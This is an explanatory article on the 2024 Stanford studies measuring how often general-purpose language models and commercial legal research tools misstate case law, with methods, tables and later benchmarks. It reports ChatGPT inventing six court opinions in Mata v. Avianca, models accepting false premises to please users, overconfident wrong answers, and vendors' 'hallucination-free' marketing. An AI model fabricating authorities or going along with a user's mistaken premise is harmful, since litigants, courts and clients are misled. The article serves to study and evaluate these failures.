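# The Stanford studies of how often language models and legal research tools get the law wrong

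## What the studies set out to measure, and why

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false text. This is commonly called "hallucination", and in law it can mean citing a court case that does not exist or misstating the ruling in a real one. In 2024, researchers associated with two Stanford University centers, the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) and the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), released two studies of how often this happens.

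*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four general-purpose language models on more than 800,000 automated questions about federal court cases. The models were not built for law and answered without a legal database. Matthew Dahl of Yale wrote the article, published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, with three Stanford researchers: Varun Magesh, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel E. Ho, the law professor who directs RegLab. All four also worked on the second study, *Hallucination-Free?*, with Faiz Surani of RegLab and Christopher D. Manning, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist. It tested legal research tools, commercial products that combine a language model with a vendor's database of legal documents, and the team graded the answers to 202 questions by hand. The results first circulated as a preprint (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), and the version of June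 3, 2024 added another product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025 (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), but its numbers still describe the products of spring 2024.

The best of the four general-purpose models, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, gave hallucinated answers to 58% of questions. The hallucination rates of the legal research tools of spring 2024 ranged from 17% to 33%. The two studies used different questions and grading, so the gap between these rates does not measure how much a legal database helps.

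### Precedent, courts and citations

Much American law consists of decisions that judges wrote in earlier disputes. The glossary of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California defines a precedent as a decision in an earlier case with similar facts and law. A precedent ordinarily governs the later case unless a party can show that the earlier court decided wrongly or that the two cases differ significantly.

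A decision binds later courts through its holding, the legal rule it establishes. The opinion also contains other material, such as the facts, both sides' arguments and an account of what the lower court did. Someone who mistakes the losing side's argument for the holding will think the law is the opposite of what it is.

A court can also overrule a precedent, which ends its authority. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and its "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The text of *Casey* does not show that it was overruled, so lawyers look up a case's later treatment in services such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Westlaw's KeyCite.

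Authority also depends on the court. U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* describes three main levels in the federal system: 94 district courts, which establish the facts and apply the law to them; 13 courts of appeals, which review whether the court below applied the law correctly; and the Supreme Court. Lower courts must follow the courts above them. A court of appeals usually sits in panels. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that once a panel has published an opinion, no later panel can overrule it, but the full court, sitting "en banc", can reconsider the point.

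In the case citation *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), the numbers refer to volume 576, page 644 of the *U.S. Reports*, which prints only Supreme Court decisions. Appeals court opinions appear in the *Federal Reporter* and district court opinions in the *Federal Supplement*, so a trained reader can tell the level of the court from the abbreviation. Someone who cites a document in a brief claims that it can be found at that location and that it supports the preceding sentence, and either claim can be false.

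### The New York sanctions and the duty to check

Both parts were false in the episode that made the problem famous. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca moved to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted legal authority that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and the research service it used gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine".

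Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) recounted in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* that Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, then to provide supporting case law, then to show him more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up." Six invented opinions reached the court. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a citation in the standard form, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), but the *Federal Reporter* has an unrelated case from another court at that place. The fake *Varghese* opinion also cited several real cases, under their correct names and numbers, for things they do not contain, so checking that those cases existed would not have revealed the error.

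On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who had signed the filing. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers stood by the cases for more than two months after Avianca reported that it could not find them. He also described the harm to others. The opposing party pays to expose the fakes, the court loses time, and the client may go without arguments based on real precedents.

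Federal Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US jurisdictions have adopted in some version, add two duties that Magesh and colleagues apply to AI. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including "thoroughness and preparation". Rule 5.3 requires lawyers who use the work of nonlawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyers' conduct fits the lawyers' own obligations. Magesh and colleagues argue that these duties create a dilemma, because lawyers who check every proposition and citation by hand lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save, while those who don't are relying on a product whose error rate no vendor has disclosed.

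A lawyer's duty to read a cited case does not depend on how often a research tool is wrong, and courts have not relaxed it. In a 2026 opinion quoted in *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that a competent and diligent attorney "must also read and reason." The error rate matters more for deciding whether a tool is worth using, for which tasks, and how suspicious to be of an answer that looks right.

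Dahl and colleagues were also concerned about people who go to court without a lawyer, who may not know how to check a citation. Cheap legal help from a chatbot could matter most to those who cannot afford any other kind, but only if the model's answers about the law are correct. In 2023 the evidence on whether they were correct was contradictory. Models had done well on bar exams and first-year law school exams, but the press kept reporting cases that models had invented. These reports showed that the error occurred, but could not show how often, or whether it was more common for obscure courts than for famous ones. Dahl and colleagues designed their study to find out.

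### Three kinds of hallucination

Computer scientists don't agree on a definition of "hallucination." Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds, according to what the output conflicts with.

The first is conflict with the prompt, the text that the user supplies. A model hallucinates in this sense if it misdescribes a judicial opinion that a lawyer has pasted in for it to summarize. The second is conflict with the training text, the material from which the model learned. Dahl and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that correctly gives the real name of Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, though nothing in its training text supports the answer. A law firm that has tuned a model on its own memos might care about this kind of conflict. The third is conflict with the facts of the world, which for legal questions means misstating the law.

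Both studies count only the third kind. Dahl and colleagues reason that lawyers can tolerate the other two and may sometimes want them, for instance when a model drops needless detail from an argument or proposes a new analogy. A misstatement of binding law has no such use. Magesh and colleagues make the same choice because lawyers use research tools to find out what the law is. They add that fidelity to the supplied text would be a better standard for contract analysis or document summaries. The rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how well a model summarizes a document it has been given.

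The second study broadens the definition by counting an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that does not support it. This is still a factual standard, because an answer that misstates what a case holds makes a false claim, even when its legal conclusion is correct.

The three kinds can also conflict with each other. Suppose a user asks why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. She joined the majority, so a correct answer has to contradict the user, while an answer that is faithful to the question will supply reasons for a dissent that never happened. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief "sycophancy". LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023) interprets the *Mata* affair in much the same way. It says the lawyers requested an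 argument for their side rather than asking a legal question, and the model used fictional law because no real law supported that argument. The prompts in the court record fit that reading. Schwartz's later requests were also worded as if the cases existed, so ChatGPT, which had no database to search, had little to go on except the request itself.

Choosing which kind of fidelity to prioritize is partly a value judgment. Dahl and colleagues suggest that people without lawyers may be best served by a model that puts the facts ahead of the prompt, while an experienced lawyer, who is less easily misled, might prefer one that puts the prompt first.

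### Closed-book and open-book answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it learned from its training text. When it works alone, it doesn't look anything up. Magesh and colleagues compare this to a closed-book exam and give the example of a model asked for the year in which the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. The year of such a famous case will appear many times in the training text, but the year of an obscure case may appear rarely or not at all. If so, the model can produce a realistic year that may or may not be accurate, and it may word that answer the same way as the answer about the famous case.

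Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, turns this into an open-book exam. The system first searches a database using the user's question. The search may match keywords, or it may convert the question and the documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The system selects a handful of documents from what may be millions, and often filters them or extracts the useful passages. It then adds this material to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. In the *Brown* example, the search finds the case by name in a legal database and retrieves its record, including the year, so the model only has to report the year given in the prompt.

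RAG ought to work well for a question like that. Magesh and colleagues had reasons to doubt that it would work as well for ordinary legal research, where the answer may be spread over several opinions from different courts and decades, or may not exist yet because no court has addressed the issue. Most search systems rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question, but a passage can match almost word for word and still come from the wrong state or from an overruled case. The model may also apply a general rule that appeared thousands of times in its training data instead of the exception in the retrieved document. And judges write opinions for readers with a lot of background knowledge, so a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right document.

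### What the vendors promised

The companies that sold these tools were more confident. Casetext, a start-up that built its assistant CoCounsel on GPT-4, said in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts", in a statement that Magesh and colleagues quote. Casetext's *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* explains that the company's engineers had instructed the system to answer from actual passages in its legal database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate." This argument rests on the system's design and assumes that a model given the right passage will read it correctly.

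Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, bought Casetext for $650 million and launched AI-Assisted Research in November 2023. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, the product manager Erik Lindberg describes hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses and says, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". The same page tells users to read the linked documents and double-check an answer before relying on it. At a press briefing, according to the ABA Journal, another executive claimed only that the tool's makers had worked to "dramatically reduce hallucinations".

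LexisNexis, by contrast, made stronger claims over time. When the company announced Lexis+ AI in May 2023, an executive said that no generative AI platform is "hallucination-free", according to ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*. By the general release on October 25, 2023, LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free linked legal citations", although the press release also said that the product "minimizes the risk" of invented content. Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, later claimed "100%" hallucination-free linked citations. As worded, the promise covers the linked citations but not the answers around them, a distinction that became part of the dispute over the study's results.

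Magesh and colleagues found no clear evidence for any of these statements, and the marketing often did not define "hallucination". Still, by January 2024 at least 41 of the 100 largest law firms in the United States had begun to use some form of AI.

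## The automated test of general-purpose models

To estimate how often models get case law wrong, Dahl and colleagues needed a large, systematic sample of questions and a way to grade the answers without reading thousands of opinions.

### Cases, tasks and models

They started from the decisions published in the *U.S. Reports*, the *Federal Reporter* and the *Federal Supplement*, and drew 5,000 cases from each of the three court levels. To keep any one period or region from dominating, they sampled separately within each year for the Supreme Court, within each circuit and year for the courts of appeals, and within each state and year for the district courts. (Most circuits are regions of the country, each with its own court of appeals.)

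The researchers wrote fourteen tasks of increasing difficulty. The four easiest cover whether a case exists, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the majority opinion. Four more require some knowledge of the opinion or whether it was later overruled: whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, a verbatim quotation, a case the opinion cites and the year it was overruled. The six hardest cover whether two cases agree, and a single case's facts, procedural posture (how it reached the court), later history, core legal question and central holding.

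The researchers tested four models from 2023 without access to outside sources: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. For the tasks with known answers, they used both a "zero-shot" prompt, which contains only the question, and a "few-shot" prompt, which puts three worked examples before the question. Each model received over 200,000 queries.

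### Two ways to count errors

For nine of the tasks, existing databases supplied the correct answers. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, to 0. At that setting a model always gives its most probable answer. The estimated hallucination rate is the share of answers that differ from the record:

rate = (1/N) × Σ I(answer ≠ known answer)

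Here N is the number of questions, and I equals 1 when the condition in parentheses holds and 0 when it does not.

No database lists the correct answer to a question such as "What was the central holding?" For the five tasks of this kind, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice at temperature 1, where answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other:

rate ≥ (1/N) × Σ I(answer 1 contradicts answer 2)

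Two of the researchers also judged 100 pairs themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.87 and 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.79.

When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, but the test misses errors that the model repeats, so the researchers call the result a lower bound. For example, when asked about the later history of Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 tended to state that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many such cases go back to a lower court. Because it repeated the same answer, the test found contradictions in only 8% of cases.

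A contradiction proves only that at least one of two answers is false, so the formula gives a minimum for how often a model errs at least once in two tries. The error rate for single answers could in theory be as low as half that figure, but in practice it seems to be well above the full figure. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took stored answers about the central holdings of 300 cases from the study's dataset and checked one answer per case against Westlaw, deliberately favoring answers that the contradiction test had passed. The test had flagged 185 of the 300 answers, indicating an error rate of 62%, but only 42 were correct, so the true error rate in this sample was 86%.

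### Results by task and court

In the published article, the pooled hallucination rate across the nine tasks with known answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), which announced the January 2024 preprint, gave a range of 69% to 88% because the researchers had not yet added GPT-4. In the second study, Magesh and colleagues later quoted the range as 58% to 82%.

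The table shows the rates for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. All rows come from few-shot prompts except the last, which comes from zero-shot prompts and is a lower bound.

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
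| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Give a quotation | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| When was it overruled? | 73% | not asked | not asked |
| Do two cases agree? | 45% | not asked | not asked |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The perfect score for naming the Supreme Court is less impressive because the question includes the citation, which reveals the level of the court and therefore the answer. At the lower levels, a model still has to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts, so random guesses would be wrong about 92% and 99% of the time. GPT-4's error rates of 49% and 83% show that it had some information about these cases, but not enough to be reliable.

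The figures for the central holding rest on only 100 cases per court level, with a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The gap between the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the courts of appeals and the district courts could be.

Accuracy also varied by circuit among the federal courts of appeals. On appeals decided since 1982, the four models together did best on cases from the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, followed by a group that includes the Second Circuit (New York), the Third and the First. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country. This broadly fits the idea that models are more accurate on cases from influential courts. The D.C. Circuit is a large exception, because lawyers generally regard it as the most influential court of appeals and the models did worst on it.

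For Supreme Court cases, the researchers measured prominence by a case's position in the citation network. The models hallucinated less often about more prominent cases, and for every model but Llama 2 the rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. Errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest cases and least common for those of 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. When the models named the wrong author of an opinion, they overused certain names. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a famous justice of the early 19th century, and PaLM 2 favored John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

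### False premises

People researching an unfamiliar subject may ask a question that rests on a mistake. To test how the models handle such false-premise questions, Dahl and colleagues asked them in what year each of 1,000 Supreme Court cases was overruled, though none had been. GPT-4 answered as if the premise were true 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82%, PaLM 2 100% and Llama 2 about 3%.

In a second test, the models had to describe what a named judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 accepted this premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, worse than GPT-3.5's 34% and 41%. The dissent test is arguably fairer than the overruling test. The overruling prompt ended with an instruction to provide the year only, so a model that followed this instruction could not object to the premise. The dissent prompt had no such restriction.

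Llama 2's low rates are weak evidence of its knowledge of the law, because a model that doubts everything will reject true premises along with false ones. It often rejected the dissent question by claiming that the case or the justice did not exist, when both were real. The researchers counted this as a successful rejection, since the existence task already measured that error. On the few-shot version of that task, Llama 2 confirmed almost none of the 15,000 real cases.

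The researchers also asked the models whether invented cases were real. GPT-3.5 said that 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district court cases were. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-4 confirmed between 76% and 83% of real cases, depending on the court, and at most 7% of fake ones. It could therefore usually tell them apart, although the researchers suggest that it simply had the opposite bias to GPT-3.5 and preferred to deny that cases exist. Names like *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong* may also have made the fakes easy to spot.

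### Confidence and accuracy

A high error rate would matter less if a model were unsure of itself whenever it was wrong, because users could then discard the doubtful answers. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, measures this. Three of the four models did not reveal their internal probabilities, so the researchers estimated confidence by asking each question ten more times at temperature 1 and counting how often the model repeated its original answer. They then calculated the expected calibration error:

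ECE = E| X − E(Y given X) |

X is the model's confidence in an answer, Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and E denotes an average. In practice, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.20.

The pooled calibration errors were 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models erred toward overconfidence. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but had a larger calibration error than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, so its mistakes were more likely to mislead. A low calibration error does not make a model useful. PaLM 2 got almost every appeals court citation wrong, yet its error on that task with zero-shot prompts was only 0.004, because its answers varied so much that its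 measured confidence was close to zero, like its accuracy.

Adjusting the confidence scores afterward reduced GPT-4's calibration error to 0.033 and Llama 2's to 0.035. Llama 2's error fell because the adjustment put all of its confidence scores below 0.3, so a user relying on those scores would trust none of its answers.

### What the 58% measures

The headline rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The simple average of the 22 GPT-4 rates in the table, excluding the central holding task, is 58%. Dropping two more tasks, the author of the opinion and the cited case, would lower it to 47%. Few lawyers ask a chatbot who wrote an opinion that they can look up, so neither figure is the chance that GPT-4 would have answered a lawyer's question falsely in 2023.

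The same error rate can also reflect different amounts of knowledge, depending on the task. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on whether a court affirmed or reversed and on whether two cases agree, so GPT-4's error rates of 45% to 50% on these tasks show almost no knowledge. A 47% error rate on a task with thousands of possible answers would show a good deal.

The sample works against the models in one respect, because it spreads the cases evenly over the years and so gives great weight to old and obscure decisions. The Supreme Court cases go back to the 1790s. This is sensible for testing what a model knows about case law as a whole, but lawyers presumably ask mostly about recent and frequently cited cases. The models did better on the frequently cited cases but worse on the newest.

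The researchers did not count a model's refusal to answer as a hallucination, which works in the models' favor. They describe such abstentions as generally rare, which is true of most tasks but not of two in the table. When asked for quotations from appeals court opinions, GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1% of the time with zero-shot prompts and 64% with few-shot prompts. According to the online appendix, it abstained 99.9% of the time in the first setting and 36% in the second. Hallucinations and abstentions add up to 100% in both settings, which leaves practically no correct quotations. The examples in the few-shot prompts made GPT-4 answer more often but not more accurately. The sums are also close to 100% for the other three models, even for Supreme Court opinions, so the test may have required a closer match than the "fuzzy" one that the article describes.

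Abstention also explains why GPT-4 seems to do better on citations in lower courts, where its hallucination rate falls from 69% to 27%. It declined to give 73% of the district court citations, and almost none of those it gave were correct. On average across the same 22 rates, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, abstained about 10% and was right about 31%.

### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then, but later tests use different questions, so none of them updates the 58% figure.

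Liu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a trend over time. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The requests imitated real court filings that contained false citations. A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to a different case. The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 had given wrong citations for 64% to 94% of cases with few-shot prompts. Much of the difference between the two GPT-3.5 results probably comes from the task. A model drafting a document can choose which cases to cite, and GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmark cases. Newer models cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. The drafting test did not check whether a real case supported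 the point the model cited it for.

Models have also become better at recalling holdings. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only a case's citation and asked them to pick its holding from five options. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 53% and the older GPT-4o-mini 35%, compared with 20% for guessing. These scores cannot be compared with the 2024 lower bounds, because choosing from a list is easier than stating a holding from memory. Still, Gemini probably could not have scored 74% without having learned a large amount of case law.

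Models did far worse on a much harder test, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026). It described the legal problem in a real opinion and asked 21 models for the authorities that the court had cited. None of the models was from the leading group of late 2026, and none scored above 7 out of 100. The scores understate how well the models can name relevant cases, because a relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. More worryingly, for 20 of the 21 models, at least 94% of low-scoring answers on the recall tasks named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty.

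The strongest current models almost never invent citations in at least one area of law. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes from memory and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Statutes may be easier to cite correctly than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested o3 and older models, 67% of the references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of the references to laws.

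The 2024 percentages should therefore not be applied to the models of 2026. Newer models do still tend to give an answer when none is correct. In another part of his study, Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings it was citing, with "none of these" as an option. When he removed the correct holding, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong one 38% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 67%. He ran the models at low reasoning settings, and higher settings might change the result.

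### People without lawyers

Dahl and colleagues argue that the people who could gain most from chatbots' free legal help also face the greatest risk from it, so chatbots could widen the gap in access to legal help. Most litigants need information about their local court, where the models did worst, rather than the Supreme Court, where they did best. People without legal training are also more likely to build a mistake into their question and less able to judge how far to trust a confident reply. The researchers think that better user education could help with both problems, but that the models' weak knowledge of lower courts and complex issues is harder to fix.

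This is an inference from how models answered standardized questions. The study did not observe any litigants or compare a chatbot's advice with no advice, which is the alternative for many of them. The improvement in newer models also weakens the part of the argument that rests on poor recall.

The part about mistaken questions has held up better. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) acknowledges large improvements since 2024 but says the most concerning outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts a user's mistaken legal premise. People who represent themselves often describe their problem in everyday language or rely on popular misconceptions about the law, and a model that accepts a misconception can give a wrong answer even if every case it cites is real.

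## The hand-graded test of commercial legal research tools

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools and GPT-4 the same 202 questions to see how much a searchable legal database helps.

### The tools and the questions

Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's cases, statutes, regulations and commentary. AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searches Westlaw's similar collection and appears to use GPT-4 to write its answers. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only about 90,000 guides and other resources written by the company's lawyers, not cases and statutes. GPT-4, in a version from April 2024, answered without searching any documents. The researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it more likely to answer than the tools were.

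Eighty of the questions cover general legal research. Some come from practice bar exams, and others ask for a well-known rule, such as the four factors that decide whether a use of copyrighted material is fair. The answers to another 70 depend on the jurisdiction or the date, for instance because the courts of appeals disagree or a recent ruling changed the law. Another 22 contain a false premise. One of these asks for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The remaining 30 ask for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

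The researchers preregistered the questions on March 22, 2024, so they could not later pick the ones that the tools got wrong. One question, about abortion law, was an exception because they had already tried it out. They reworded 15 questions after registration, mostly to make clear that they meant a federal court. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the tools' hallucination rates by one or two percentage points and GPT-4's by four.

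LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated access, and the researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand, starting a new conversation every time. They finished testing Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 by April 22. They tested the Westlaw tool from May 23 to 27, after Thomson Reuters gave them access.

### How the researchers graded the answers

Magesh and colleagues graded each answer for correctness and each correct answer for groundedness, meaning how well its citations support it. They illustrate the grades with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell* is correct and grounded, so it counts as accurate. If it says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is misgrounded and counts as hallucinated. If it says yes but cites nothing, it is ungrounded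 and counts as incomplete. An answer that denies the right is false and counts as hallucinated, while a refusal counts as incomplete.

"Grounded" has a stricter meaning in the study than in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it matches the documents the system retrieved. Under its rules, an answer that accurately describes a case from the wrong state is misgrounded.

Some other grading rules were also strict. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. On the ten questions that asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, an answer failed if it left out the name of the court. Other rules were lenient. A true answer that missed part of the question counted as correct, and on false-premise questions a tool could pass by reporting that it had found nothing on the topic.

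Three graders divided the answers among themselves. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and did not see the earlier grades, then graded a random sample of 48. The fourth grader agreed with the original label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) 85.4% of the time, or on 41 of the 48. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

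The study's kappa was 0.77, which is good for a task that requires legal judgment, but two careful readers still disagreed on about one answer in seven. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.37.

### Results

The table shows the results for the products as they were in spring 2024. The last column, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix, gives the hallucinated share of all answers except incomplete ones.

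| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (closed-book) | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The published figures differ slightly. The article's text reports that 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), which announced the study, gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as more than 34%.

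Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of 202 questions, but Lexis+ AI gave 37 incomplete answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave 128. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 34 of 165 (21%) and Ask Practical Law AI in 34 of 74 (46%). Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate is low because so many of its answers were incomplete. It had no case law to search, and all 20 of its answers about how one Supreme Court case had treated another were incomplete.

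An incomplete answer wastes some of the user's time but does not mislead. The last column is more useful for someone deciding whether to trust an answer that looks complete. By that measure, neither Thomson Reuters product did clearly better than GPT-4 did without searching any documents.

The study's own chart of hallucinations among "direct" responses supports the same conclusion. Magesh and colleagues do not define a direct response precisely, and if the term includes correct answers without citations, their percentages will be somewhat lower than those in the table. They too find that GPT-4's answers were not significantly less trustworthy than those of the two Thomson Reuters products, and that Lexis+ AI's answers were significantly more trustworthy than those of either Thomson Reuters product. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, which covers the version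 of the study without the Westlaw tool, reports that Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained hallucinations more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI's.

With 202 questions, chance alone could have moved these rates by several points. For a rate of 17%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 202) ≈ 0.05

so the plausible range is about 12% to 22%. For Westlaw's 33% it is about 26% to 39%. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. The 46% for Ask Practical Law AI rests on only 74 answers and could be off by 11 points either way. These margins do not cover errors in grading, or any difference between the test questions and the ones that lawyers usually ask.

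The database helped most on the kinds of questions that GPT-4 answered worst from memory. On 11 questions about recent changes in the law, GPT-4 hallucinated 9 times and Lexis+ AI 3 times. On 10 questions about who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 was wrong 9 times, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw were never wrong, mostly because they rarely gave an answer. On 20 questions about well-known legal rules, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Lexis+ AI never, but Westlaw hallucinated 9 times. These groups of questions are small, so only large differences mean much, but the gap between GPT-4 and Westlaw is large. A model that could recite the rules from memory evidently did worse as part of a product that also searched for them.

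### Answer length

Westlaw may have hallucinated more often partly because its answers were longer. Excluding refusals, they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A single false statement was enough to count an answer as a hallucination, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

A rough calculation suggests that the greater length of Westlaw's answers explains a little less than half of the gap between its hallucination rate and Lexis+ AI's. The calculation assumes that every stretch of text is equally likely to contain an error and that both tools made errors at the same rate per word. Lexis+ AI's complete answers were free of hallucinations 79% of the time, so answers 350/219 times as long would be free of them 0.79^(350/219) of the time, or about 69%. Length alone would then raise the hallucinated share from 21% to 31%, but Westlaw's actual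 share was 44%. Length doesn't explain the high share for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers and had about the same share as Westlaw.

Length is therefore a partial defense of Westlaw's accuracy per statement, but a weaker defense of the product, because an extra 130 words give a lawyer more to check and make the answer more likely to contain something false. The extra text would be worth checking if it were useful to the lawyer, but the study did not grade usefulness.

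Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli have since tested eight legal RAG systems, scoring individual claims as well as whole answers, which helps distinguish error-prone systems from wordy ones. The questions covered European data protection law and one country's civil law, and the share of answers with hallucinations ranged from less than 10% to nearly half.

### Where the errors came from

A legal research tool can make mistakes when searching, choosing which sources to rely on, or writing the answer. All three tools list the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answer and infer what probably went wrong. They could not see which passages the model had received, so the causes are informed guesses. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

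| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the most relevant documents. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts but whose conduct was immoral anyway. The tool relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Sometimes a good search requires legal analysis first. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The issue was whether the airline had been negligent, but Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

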